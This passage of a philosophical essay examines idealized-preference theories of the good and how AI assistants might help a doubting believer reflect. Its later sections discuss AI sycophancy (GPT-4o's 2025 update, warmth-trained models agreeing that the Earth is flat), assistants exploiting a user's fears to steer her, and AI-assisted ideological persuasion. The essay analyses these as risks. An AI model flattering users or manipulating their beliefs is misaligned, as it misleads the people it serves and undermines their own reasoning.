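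Suppose she experiences the lives one after another. In one of Sobel's examples, once she has had many kisses, she can't experience a first kiss as someone who has never kissed anybody would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each first kiss as a first kiss, but she still has to combine the verdicts of people with different values. We could restore all her memories at the end, but it isn't clear that a woman who remembers a thousand lives could judge fairly between them. Sobel even suggests that she might wish her original, limited life were over. Murphy (1999) reports that Sobel thinks the limits these theories remove play a fundamental part in how we come to value things at all.

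*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices like the one between a religious and a secular life. People come to value some of what their chosen life contains, so each life tends to produce people who approve of it. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, describes a starker choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she might have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

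Rosati also doubts that people would care what such an adviser wanted. A tactless man's adviser, for example, would need empathy to understand how his remarks hurt his friends. If the man has no empathy himself, he may care as little about the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate lover's recommendation. Norlin replies that whether real people would care is an empirical question, and that Rosati hasn't shown the adviser to be impossible. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options, not to a theory that asks what people would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing.

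Brandt had already limited the information to the science of the person's day, but Loeb (1995) objected that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. A smoker in 1920 could have reviewed all the available science and still wanted to smoke, so his desire was rational on Brandt's definition, even though cigarettes were as harmful then as they are now. If we remove the limit, we return to an adviser who knows far more than the smoker and may no longer resemble him. Loeb concluded that no single theory could satisfy both intuitions that make full information attractive, one of which is that a person's good must be able to motivate them.

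Velleman objects that even a fixed set of facts doesn't settle what a person would want, because the same facts can be presented in words, pictures or statistics, and people respond differently to each. A patient who hears that 90 per cent of people survive an operation may agree to it, then hesitate when he hears that 10 per cent die. Telling him to represent the facts vividly doesn't help, because he can represent either statement vividly. To say which one he should use, we would need a view of how he should respond, but Brandt wanted the procedure to be free of values.

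The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, replies to Sobel that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard that no way of making moral decisions could meet. One commenter on the essay imagines choosing between a day with a good book and a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, and has no trouble comparing them. Another answers that solving an easy case doesn't show that all cases can be solved. A third suggests that if well-informed versions of someone disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better for that person.

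I think these replies save the idea of an adviser for many ordinary decisions.

 

They help less with the homeschoolers, because a devout life and a secular one are among the hardest to compare from a neutral position. Someone might learn enough about both to correct many illusions and still be able to judge between them only by the values of one or the other.

### What justifies the improvements

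David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If a person's desires create their good, it is unclear why a subjectivist should use improved desires instead of actual ones. Enoch compares improving desires to making sure a watch's battery is charged. We do that because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving someone's desires seems to make sense only if what is good for them doesn't depend on those desires, which subjectivists deny.

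Subjectivists might answer that improved desires give more believable results. Enoch replies that appealing to them is ad hoc unless subjectivists have another reason for it. Subjectivists might also point out that people ordinarily trust informed desires more. Enoch thinks this trust rests on the assumption, perhaps wrong, that there are independent facts about value. He concedes that his argument has less force against subjectivists who openly want to revise our ordinary idea of value.

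Sobel replied in 2009 that the improvements track what the options are really like, not their value. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without realizing that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants a marriage that exists only in her imagination, not the one she would get. Sobel compares the improvements to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the person's palate, vary the order of the flavours and make sure that toothpaste doesn't affect the first taste. They can do all this without knowing which flavour ought to win. Sobel says the person needs a "perfect forecast" of each option, a phrase he borrows from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

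Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's explanation is convincing for cases like Alfred's puppy, where someone wants a thing only because they have the wrong idea of it. The explanation depends on whether a perfect forecast is possible. Sobel acknowledges that his argument about first kisses would damage full-information theories if there were no intelligible way to provide such a forecast. His explanation also covers only some of the improvements that philosophers and Yudkowsky have proposed. A more accurate forecast doesn't explain why the improved person should be more consistent, or closer to the person they wish they were. Giovanni, for example, may know exactly what it is like to own the suit and what his money could do for the distant child.

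Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides have overlooked the different purposes that idealization can serve. He thinks subjectivism requires idealization, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. His earlier paper *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012) offers one alternative to full information, which is to ask what people would judge good for themselves if those judgments were coherent and complete. The answer draws on what a person's own outlook implies, so a subjectivist can more easily explain why it matters. To be coherent, Giovanni would have to give up at least one of his three beliefs, but coherence alone wouldn't determine which.

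## Which process of reflection should count

Giovanni could become consistent in more than one way, so anyone who says that his values are the ones he would hold after ideal reflection has to say which process of reflection counts. Carlsmith addressed this problem in a 2021 essay, "On the limits of idealized values". He had been inclined towards idealizing subjectivism, the view that an improved version of a person determines what is valuable for them, but came to doubt that it could supply the authoritative standard that some people want from it.

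Carlsmith assumes that a person's beliefs, desires and habits of thought form a tangle. For a subjectivist, the person's values are whatever emerges once the right process of reflection has sorted it out, but it is hard to say which process is right. Subjectivists can't choose the one that leaves the person's values unchanged, because there is no settled set to compare with the result. They can't choose the one that best tracks the truth about value either, because they deny that there is a separate truth to track. Yet some processes must be wrong, since a skilled enough brain surgeon could make anyone want to eat bricks. The problem wouldn't arise for Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in one place in its software. They could make Clippy far more intelligent, then check that the goal was still there. If people had such a place in their heads, we could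 read their values directly and wouldn't need to idealize anyone.

### A wiser self who makes no sense

In most versions of the theory, the improved person has full information. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts and everything that follows from them, so this person could not simply be someone like oneself who has read more. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

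Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, whose appeal he can already see. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become a stranger with odd tastes. Someone who believed in independent facts about value could argue that a being who knows more about everything else probably knows more about value too. A subjectivist can't argue this, because subjectivists don't think such facts exist.

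Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog would ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy, and Carlsmith wonders why the question should carry more weight when we ask it about a human. One difference is that many people want to be better informed and dogs presumably don't, but that answer relies on what people already want. A reader of Carlsmith's essay said he would trust a wiser self who stayed within the range of human minds, but not one who went beyond it. That seems sensible, though it requires someone to decide how much wisdom is enough.

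### Insight or mind-hacking

Ideal reflection excludes manipulation by definition, so we need a way to recognize manipulation. When someone's factual beliefs change, we can often check whether the new beliefs are true. If an orator convinces a crowd that two plus two is five, he has misled them. But if there is no independent truth about values, we can't check a change of values in this way.

Another test Carlsmith considers is whether the method would have worked with any message. If a pattern of pixels could make people believe anything, it would be a bad reason to believe something in particular. But most of us love the town we grew up in and would have loved a different town just as much if we had grown up there, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. The test also misses messages that work only because of what they say.

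Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Today she would call the book brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had helped her see the truth. Or suppose that people who spend time in a bliss machine come to regard it as the highest good. The machine sends strong reward signals to their brains, but travel, good food and love also work through such signals. We could say these people have become addicted, or that they have learned how good the experience is.

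In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, which builds on Carlsmith's essay, Lukas Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it. The change might feel to them like being convinced by a moral theory about sweets. Gloor calls such influences unfairly persuasive because they exploit how our minds work and don't reveal what we truly want.

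We could explain to people how an influence works and see whether it still moves them. This would help with someone like Betty, who would drop her cause if she knew she had taken it up to impress a friend. It would help less with the bliss machine, because a user who knows all about reward signals can correctly answer that love works in much the same way.

### Choosing a process for everyone

We might hope to find a process that is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. Carlsmith regards full information as the best candidate. It prevents mistakes about means, like Fred's when he asked for the wrong box, which is one reason to require it. But we also want reflection to settle conflicts like Giovanni's, which involve no such mistake.

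The other reason is that someone who knows everything has nothing more to learn from the world, and so has nothing to wait for. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he points out that it is little help to a follower of David Hume, who held that we can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone. On that view, even people who knew everything would still have to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition.

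Subjectivists could choose a process of reflection by looking to science, where we can check which habits of reasoning lead to the truth. If simple theories tend to do better in physics, perhaps we should prefer simple moral theories too. Carlsmith asks why we should apply habits we value for their accuracy to ethics, where subjectivists think there is nothing to be accurate about. A more elaborate procedure might have thousands of copies of a person argue, bet and vote, but choosing the voting rules would require a value judgment.

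Requiring full information also doesn't specify the order in which people learn things. Their conclusions may depend on that order, which philosophers call path dependence. In everyday life they plainly do. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency, and moves to Delaware with her. He is soon reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. In ideal reflection he would eventually read every book and meet everyone else too, but meeting Suzy first might still make a difference.

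Gloor suggests this could happen because people may become more attached to their principles each time they fit them together with everything they know. Suppose a woman with no settled view will adopt the view in any book whose arguments have a strength of at least 3. Once she has worked a view into the rest of her thinking, only arguments with a strength of at least 5 will change her mind. If a book defending altruism and a book defending egoism both have a strength of 4, she will keep whichever view she reads about first, even though she reads both. Ten books can be read in more than 3.6 million orders, and "full information" doesn't specify which order to use.

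Gloor notes that with advanced enough technology, people could test whether the order in which they read authors affects the values they end up with. They would simulate near-copies of themselves who read the same authors in different orders. If almost all the copies agreed, the order would hardly matter. If the copies split, the person would have what Gloor calls under-defined values, meaning that nothing about the person singles out one set of values as theirs.

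The setting also matters. Loneliness might distort the judgment of people who spend years thinking alone, but companions would bring social pressure. Without rivals to impress, people might think more honestly, or they might adopt ideals they could never live by. Gloor adds that if the outside world were paused, with nobody to rescue from poverty or abuse, people might be less likely to devote themselves to fighting these problems.

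### Letting the person choose

A subjectivist can reply that the right process of reflection for each person is the one she trusts. If she values empathy and calm, her improved self should be empathetic and calm. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about what to value. Telling her to settle this by her favourite method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote using the best rule. Her choice of method might even depend on something arbitrary, such as the weather or what she had for breakfast.

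This approach also lets a person's views about reflection override all their other attitudes. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would want her improved self to lose the cruel desire, but the wish and the desire are both just things she wants. It seems obvious that the wish should win, partly because we dislike cruelty. A zealot might pity heretics and wish he didn't. If such wishes always win, his improved self will have no pity.

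If people's present preferences determine which process of reflection counts, people can't be mistaken about which process to use. Yet we often seem to discover mistakes of this kind. A man might admire strict consistency until he learns that it would require him to care no more about his daughter than about a stranger. He could reasonably conclude that his method is flawed. A rule that his current method always overrides his other judgments would prevent him from drawing that conclusion.

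### Why endorsing the process proves little

To let people correct such mistakes, we might ask which process of reflection they would choose if they were wiser. But to find that out, we would already need to have chosen a process. We could avoid this circularity by accepting any process that leaves the person glad to have gone through it.

Carlsmith objects that the requirement that people approve of the process afterwards is too easy to satisfy. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would approve of the brainwashing because it had led to more paperclips, and would perhaps describe it as seeing the light. Many processes that give people a new goal will also give them a reason to be glad of the process.

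Suppose that 95 per cent of people who have gained a real insight endorse the process that changed them, and so do 95 per cent of people whose minds have been hacked. By Bayes' rule, a person's endorsement then doesn't change the odds that they gained insight rather than being hacked. Regret would be more informative. If most people who go through a process later wish they hadn't, even by the standards it gave them, we have a good reason to avoid it. Asking people whether they endorse the process that changed them can therefore help us reject some processes, but it can't show that the remaining ones are sound.

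In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, a summary of her 2014 book, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Every vampire you meet recommends it. A friend who has already accepted tells you that he had doubts at first, and that you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you are one. Paul points out that the bite may have twisted their desires. People who join a church and people who leave one often say that they finally see clearly, and an outsider can't tell which group is right by counting how many are satisfied.

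Adding more checks to a process of reflection doesn't settle which process should count. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He can't see why he should stop there when he could have a hundred copies, a billion years or someone to check the checkers. He compares the search for a better process to a game of naming the largest number.

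### Choices that change the chooser

For Paul, a transformative experience teaches people what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and changes their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* uses the durian, a strong-smelling fruit, to illustrate the first of these effects. Tasting it teaches you what it is like and whether you like it, but you remain much the same person. Becoming a parent usually also changes what you care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that Helen De Cruz and Rebecca Chan argue the same about religious conversion.

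These experiences cause trouble for the usual way of making decisions, in which we estimate how good and how likely each outcome is. A childless woman who wants to choose by what parenthood would be like for her can't estimate how good it would be, and she doesn't know whether to use her current preferences or the ones she might have as a parent. A devout woman who had to live a secular life to judge it fairly would face the same problems. By the end of her reflection, she might no longer have the concerns she began with.

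Some philosophers think this exaggerates our ignorance. Elizabeth Harman argues that you can learn something about being a parent by helping to raise a much younger sibling. Paul answers that parenthood may not be transformative for someone who has done that. Others imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though none of them can describe it. It seems rational to look. But this reply is weaker when the experience also changes people's values, because the good reports then come from people it has changed, as with the vampires.

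Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group and combining their preferences. As a much simplified example, suppose a devout woman rates a devout life at 10 and a secular one at 2. If she left her church, she would rate the devout life at 4 and the secular one at 9.

| Weight given to the self who has left | Devout life | Secular life |
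|---|---|---|
| One half | **7** | 5.5 |
| Three quarters | 5.5 | **7.25** |

Someone has to choose the weights, and here that choice determines the result. Paul objects that the method treats our future selves like other people and that we may not be able to compare the two selves' ratings on one scale.

The later self also doesn't obviously deserve more weight for having seen more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that he will then lose his ideals, and he tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as no longer existing. Unlike his younger self, the older man will know what it is like to own a fortune, but his wife could still reasonably believe that wealth had corrupted him.

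Paul suggests that we make such choices by asking whether we want to discover who we would become. This makes it easier to understand someone who declines a life-changing experience, but it doesn't excuse them from all learning, since most people can learn how geologists date rocks without becoming a different person.

### A man who won't doubt scripture

A deacon in the pastor's congregation reflects often and seriously. He studies, prays and asks older members for advice. But whenever an argument contradicts scripture, he concludes that the argument must contain a mistake.

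If ideal reflection requires full information, the deacon's improved self has to weigh the evidence against scripture, which his own rule forbids. If we use the process he accepts now, he can never find out that the rule was wrong. If we ask what a wiser deacon would choose, the answer depends on how he became wiser, because he would praise whichever process he had followed, whether he had kept to the rule or lost his faith through open inquiry.

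Whether giving him full information would respect him or override him depends on why he follows the rule. If he follows it because he wants to obey God and believes that scripture is God's word, facts can help him do what he already wants. Members of some Appalachian churches handle venomous snakes because of a verse at the end of Mark's Gospel. The two oldest complete copies of that Gospel lack the verse, and most scholars think someone added it later. Respect for scripture might lead a snake handler who learned this to stop. Sobel argues that a good isn't alien to us just because we don't yet know we would want it. He thinks it would be strange to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because the desires we would form after hearing their answers seemed alien to us.

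But the deacon may value the refusal to doubt for its own sake. A husband might decline to open a file about his wife's past, even if he knew it was accurate, because he thinks reading it would be disloyal. Similarly, the deacon may feel that an improved self who had weighed every objection had already been disloyal to his faith. Making that self the judge of his values would override something he cares about. Bernard Williams, as Sobel reports, justified using better-informed desires by claiming that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed, but the deacon may not have that interest where his faith is concerned. Carlsmith raises a similar case, of someone whose way of making decisions involves closing off inquiry, and leaves open whether we should make that person's idealized self fully informed.

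This uncertainty doesn't apply to the deacon's factual beliefs, because we can judge a process of reflection by whether it gets the age of the Earth right. Loyalty might give the deacon a reason not to look at the evidence, but it isn't evidence that the Earth is young.

Gloor defends people who reflect conservatively, meaning that they protect some convictions while thinking about everything else. He doesn't think extreme openness or extreme conservatism suits most people. He argues that a runner who has chosen to train for marathons doesn't have to reconsider just because sprinting is another good way to be fit. The deacon can't easily use this defence, because he thinks people who reject scripture are wrong, whereas the runner admits that the sprinter's ideal is as good as his own. If there is a truth about who is right, the deacon needs a way to find it, and his rule would protect a false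 scripture just as well as a true one.

### Advisers without authority

The choice of process would matter little if every reasonable process led to the same conclusions. Carlsmith allows that this might happen. Perhaps anyone who really understood galaxy Joe's machines would feel the same way about them, however they came to understand them. We don't know, because nobody has been able to run these processes on a real person.

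Partial agreement among a person's possible improved selves might be enough for many purposes. They might disagree about a great deal while none of them wanted to torture cats or spend a fortune on eating bricks, and the person would then have good reason to avoid both. Similarly, some people are clearly bald even though "bald" is a vague word. The pastor's improved selves might all agree that he shouldn't beat children, yet disagree about whether he should filter what children read.

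One reply to Carlsmith recommends small steps. People who are exhausted or afraid can agree that they would think better if they were rested and safe. Once they are, they can choose the next improvement. This avoids much of the circularity, because an actual person understands and approves each change. But the proposer concedes that the obvious improvements soon run out, and that even early steps can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others. Small steps can also add up to a large change, just as thirty years together can turn a couple into people their younger selves could not have imagined.

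Gloor argues that only people who haven't made up their minds have nothing to lose by trusting reflection. They gain if the processes agree and lose nothing if they don't. But someone with firm convictions could lose them by following a process that was no better justified.

Carlsmith concludes that we can't leave all our choices to an improved self. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information. Once you have that information, this rule can't guide you any further, and you still have to decide. He thinks subjectivists should accept that people partly create their values by making such decisions, which is closer to existentialism than to the idea that our true values already exist for us to discover. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out how these choices can avoid being arbitrary.

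Carlsmith still finds imagined selves useful as advisers. One is a ghost who has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost partly because he can understand it. If it built a civilization of strange new minds, he would stay interested but feel less and less sure that he should defer to them. A friend was upset by the thought that their idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it.

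The pastor, too, could learn that most of his improved selves would take down the content filters, and still decide to leave them up. On Carlsmith's view, he would be responsible for that decision, and their disagreement wouldn't by itself make it a mistake. But he can't decide what the filters do to the children, because that is a question of fact.

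## What an aligned, emotionally intelligent assistant would add

An AI assistant could do some of what Carlsmith imagines a patient ghost doing. It could tell the pastor what is known about how filters affect children, at any hour and for as long as he liked. People who expect ideal reflection to correct mistakes often imagine everyone having such an assistant, which they describe as aligned and emotionally intelligent. Both terms are ambiguous, and on some readings the assistant would help people keep their mistaken beliefs.

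### Three answers to the same believer

Hannah teaches Sunday school in the pastor's congregation. She has read that scientists have counted about 60,000 yearly layers in Greenland's ice, which doesn't fit an Earth less than ten thousand years old. Late one night she tells her assistant that she is frightened of losing her faith and asks for help. She has told it before that she wants to know the truth and that she doesn't want anyone to talk her out of her church.

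An assistant aligned with her present beliefs would treat the young Earth as settled. It might say that a single storm can lay down several layers, and recommend a creationist book. That could help her sleep. But her present beliefs include a doubt, so the assistant has to choose which to support, and this response favors the one she has held longer.

An assistant aligned with her present wishes about reflection would start from how she wants to think. Because she has asked for the truth, it would tell her that the layers are good evidence of an old Earth, and that researchers have checked the count against ash from eruptions of known date. Because she wants to stay in her church, it would add that many devout Christians accept an old Earth, then say no more unless she asked. The deacon rejects every argument against scripture, so with him this assistant would behave much like the first one.

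An assistant aligned with Hannah's extrapolated preferences would try to serve the person she would be after ideal reflection. If it predicted that this person would be glad to have left the church, it might start encouraging Hannah to make friends outside the congregation. If it predicted that she would keep a less literal faith, it might introduce Hannah to a church that accepts an old Earth. Hannah couldn't check either prediction, and a different idealization procedure might have produced the other one. She could also end up living by the conclusions of ideal reflection without having done that reflection herself.

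Optimists therefore need an extra assumption whichever assistant they have in mind. The second assistant helps only people who want to reflect, and the third helps only if its designers chose a sound idealization procedure.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects to treating anyone's preferences as a fixed target. It draws on psychology and economics to argue that preferences have several layers, from passing urges to a sense of identity and abstract values, and that people form them partly through the tools they use. Hannah wants to stop feeling afraid, to be truthful and to belong to her church, and the assistant's reply may strengthen one of these wishes at the expense of another. Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. If conversation works the same way, an assistant could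 influence Hannah more easily now than before she had doubts.

They would judge the assistant by how it changes Hannah over time, including whether she would endorse the changes on reflection. Someone should keep track of those changes. But Carlsmith's objection to relying on endorsement applies here too, because Hannah might endorse whichever changes the assistant had caused.

### What developers ask of their assistants

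OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec itself and instructions from the company, developers and users. If the company trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The same concern counts against the third assistant, because its makers would have to decide what an improved Hannah is like.

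OpenAI doesn't seem to want the first assistant either. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of the February 2025 version, describes assistants that help users make their own best decisions, default to objectivity, and avoid steering people with an agenda. But users can change some of these defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users or developers override user-level defaults. So the pastor could probably ask for lessons written from a creationist point of view, and a church that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model could make that the default for its members.

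OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user who asks which year the Flood carved the Grand Canyon assumes that the Flood carved it.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. Anthropic also accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse doing so if they reflected on it. This condition brings a small degree of idealization into a commercial product. The constitution also treats explaining a religious teaching in believers' own terms as honest, because the context makes clear that Claude isn't endorsing the teaching. Claude could therefore tell Hannah what her church says about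 Genesis, but if she sincerely asked how old the Earth is, it should answer truthfully.

Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own rules prohibited this.

### Comfort, influence and warmth

An emotionally intelligent assistant might help Hannah with what makes it hard for her to think. She is ashamed to tell her husband about her doubts, and she could lose the friends who look after her children. The assistant could help her rehearse telling her husband, or point out that she doesn't have to settle the age of the Earth tonight. This wouldn't give her new evidence about ice, but it might help her consider the evidence more calmly.

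"Emotionally intelligent" can also mean good at influencing people, which takes much the same knowledge as helping them. Emotional skill therefore makes an assistant more dangerous if its aims are bad, as well as more useful if they are good. An assistant that knows how much Hannah fears disappointing her mother could help her plan what to tell her mother. It could also use that fear to keep Hannah from changing her mind, by mentioning her mother whenever she seemed about to.

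Even well-meant warmth can do harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on real conversations between people and chatbots, after rewriting the chatbots' replies to sound warmer. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which required every fact to stay the same and asked for empathy, reassurance, validation of the person's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend.

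Ibrahim and her co-authors then asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers, about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was higher by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap changed when users added something personal to the question:

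| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. In her late-night message, Hannah is also upset and asking about a false belief.

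To check whether any retraining would have caused the same problem, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the problem.

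These results are a serious warning, but they concern a style of speech. A good nurse can comfort a frightened patient without agreeing with his mistaken beliefs about his illness, and training a model to reassure people doesn't teach it to distinguish comforting from agreeing. The five models also date from 2024 and are far less capable than today's. Developers may be able to build an assistant that is both kind and accurate, but they can't assume that making it kinder will leave its accuracy unchanged.

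### Arguing, asking, and starting from the user's values

An assistant could help Hannah by arguing for a conclusion, setting out the evidence from the ice and answering her objections one at a time. This suits the question of the Earth's age, which has a right answer, and such dialogues have changed some people's factual beliefs in experiments. It is less suited to the question of how to raise her children, because the assistant may have no conclusion it is entitled to press on her.

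In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed another design, a "Socratic assistant" that would ask users what they mean, which facts they rely on and whether their reasons support their conclusions, then let them decide for themselves. Lara and Deckers preferred this to an adviser that takes a person's values as given and works out what follows, because that adviser's users would get little practice in moral thinking.

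An observation by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel supports them. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports that he sees a large difference between nodding along to a text and producing one. He was warning philosophers against merely checking what an AI had written for them. Hannah could likewise nod along to a fluent case for or against her church, whereas she has to find her own words to answer a question.

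Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system that works partly like this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They asked 21 people to judge whether a computer-controlled character was behaving respectfully as it picked apples on a grid divided into orchards with different owners. A language model guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to each person, suggested others and asked why they did or didn't matter. The system then predicted the person's judgments of new scenes with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a version without this dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it.

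Several participants in the first study said that the model's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect, though at least one kept their original view. Since they judged the test scenes after the conversation, we can't tell from the higher accuracy whether the system had discovered their values or helped to shape them. A Socratic assistant would have the same problem. If it asked Hannah how ice forms, but never what her church had done for her family, it could lead her towards a conclusion without stating it.

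A third design reasons from the user's own values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied whether people want this from an adviser. They gave 121 adults in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with advice from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation at work. Someone who cared more about other people than about achievement would have seen these replies:

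| Adviser | Recommendation and reason | How often participants chose this kind of adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Shares their reasons but not their decision | Stay at home, because friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself. | 40 per cent |
| Shares both | Go to the party, because being there shows that you care. | 31 per cent |
| Shares their decision but not their reasons | Go to the party, because it will help your reputation. | 29 per cent |

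So the most popular adviser used people's own values to recommend the option that those values seemed to count against. This gives some hope that people will listen to challenges. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may already have favoured the option this adviser recommended. The study also recorded which adviser people chose, but not whether the advice changed their minds.

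The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would say, and many wanted no adviser at all. Participants refused an adviser in 12 per cent of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act for them. In an exploratory analysis, people with the clearest priorities among their values refused to consult an AI in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for people with the least clear priorities. If the same is true of religious commitments, the pastor would be less likely than Hannah to ask an AI for advice.

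Such an assistant might remind Hannah that she teaches children to be truthful, and suggest she check whether what she tells them about the Earth is true. She might welcome that more than a lecture on geology. But starting from her values wouldn't prevent manipulation. In every dilemma, Park and colleagues had arguments for both decisions from each of the two competing values. A capable assistant could probably use Hannah's values to argue for any conclusion.

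### Advisers who agree with us

People also decide which advisers to keep. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, lists several ways a person's preferences about their own thinking might be wrong. One is the preference many powerful people show for "advisors who reinforce one's existing beliefs".

Dai was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had argued for making AI corrigible. Roughly, a corrigible AI helps people keep control of it and correct its mistakes. Christiano thought such an AI wouldn't need a perfect understanding of what its user wants. Even a rough understanding would include the user's wish to have its errors fixed, so he expected the errors to shrink over time.

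Dai points out that the user's own values may also contain errors, if values can be wrong, and that the user may not want those errors fixed. If the pastor dislikes criticism, an assistant that understands him well will learn not to criticize him. To call the result safe, we would have to assume that people with mistaken values tend to move towards better ones. But if they did, Dai argues, other kinds of AI could also start from imperfect values and improve, and Christiano's approach would lose much of its advantage.

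One reply is that corrigible AI at least makes mistaken values less likely to become permanent. Dai isn't convinced, because an obedient AI could entrench its user's bad habits of thought. He suggests an AI built to learn people's values might sometimes be safer, since its developers could inspect what it had learned about how people want to think and might notice a problem.

In another exchange, Dai asked Christiano how an assistant could protect him from someone who used AI to convert him to an ideology through long, ordinary-looking conversations. Christiano answered that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one. If an attacker's AI chooses the most persuasive of a thousand possible remarks, an equally capable defender can foresee its effect and warn Dai. If several remarks push Dai the same way, the defender should suspect that the pattern isn't a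 coincidence.

Dai replied that the attack might depend on a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his assistant could detect. He also worried that an assistant might compare messages with what their senders would naturally say, and so mistake a real change of mind for tampering. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects instead of guessing whether the sender had been compromised. He conceded that this becomes harder if we can't clearly separate manipulation from honest deliberation.

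Christiano's answer is convincing when an outside attacker relies on false factual claims and the defender's AI is as good as the attacker's. It doesn't address a user who wants to be flattered. The pastor could tell his own assistant to screen out critics, and a better assistant would do this more thoroughly. The study by Park and colleagues gives some reason to hope that most people aren't like the pastor, though the dilemmas it used didn't threaten anyone's faith.

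### Can an AI do philosophy well?

Hannah may ask her assistant whether loyalty can justify ignoring evidence, or whether a devout life is better than a secular one. To help her, the assistant needs to be good at philosophy, where people often can't check an answer even after hearing it.

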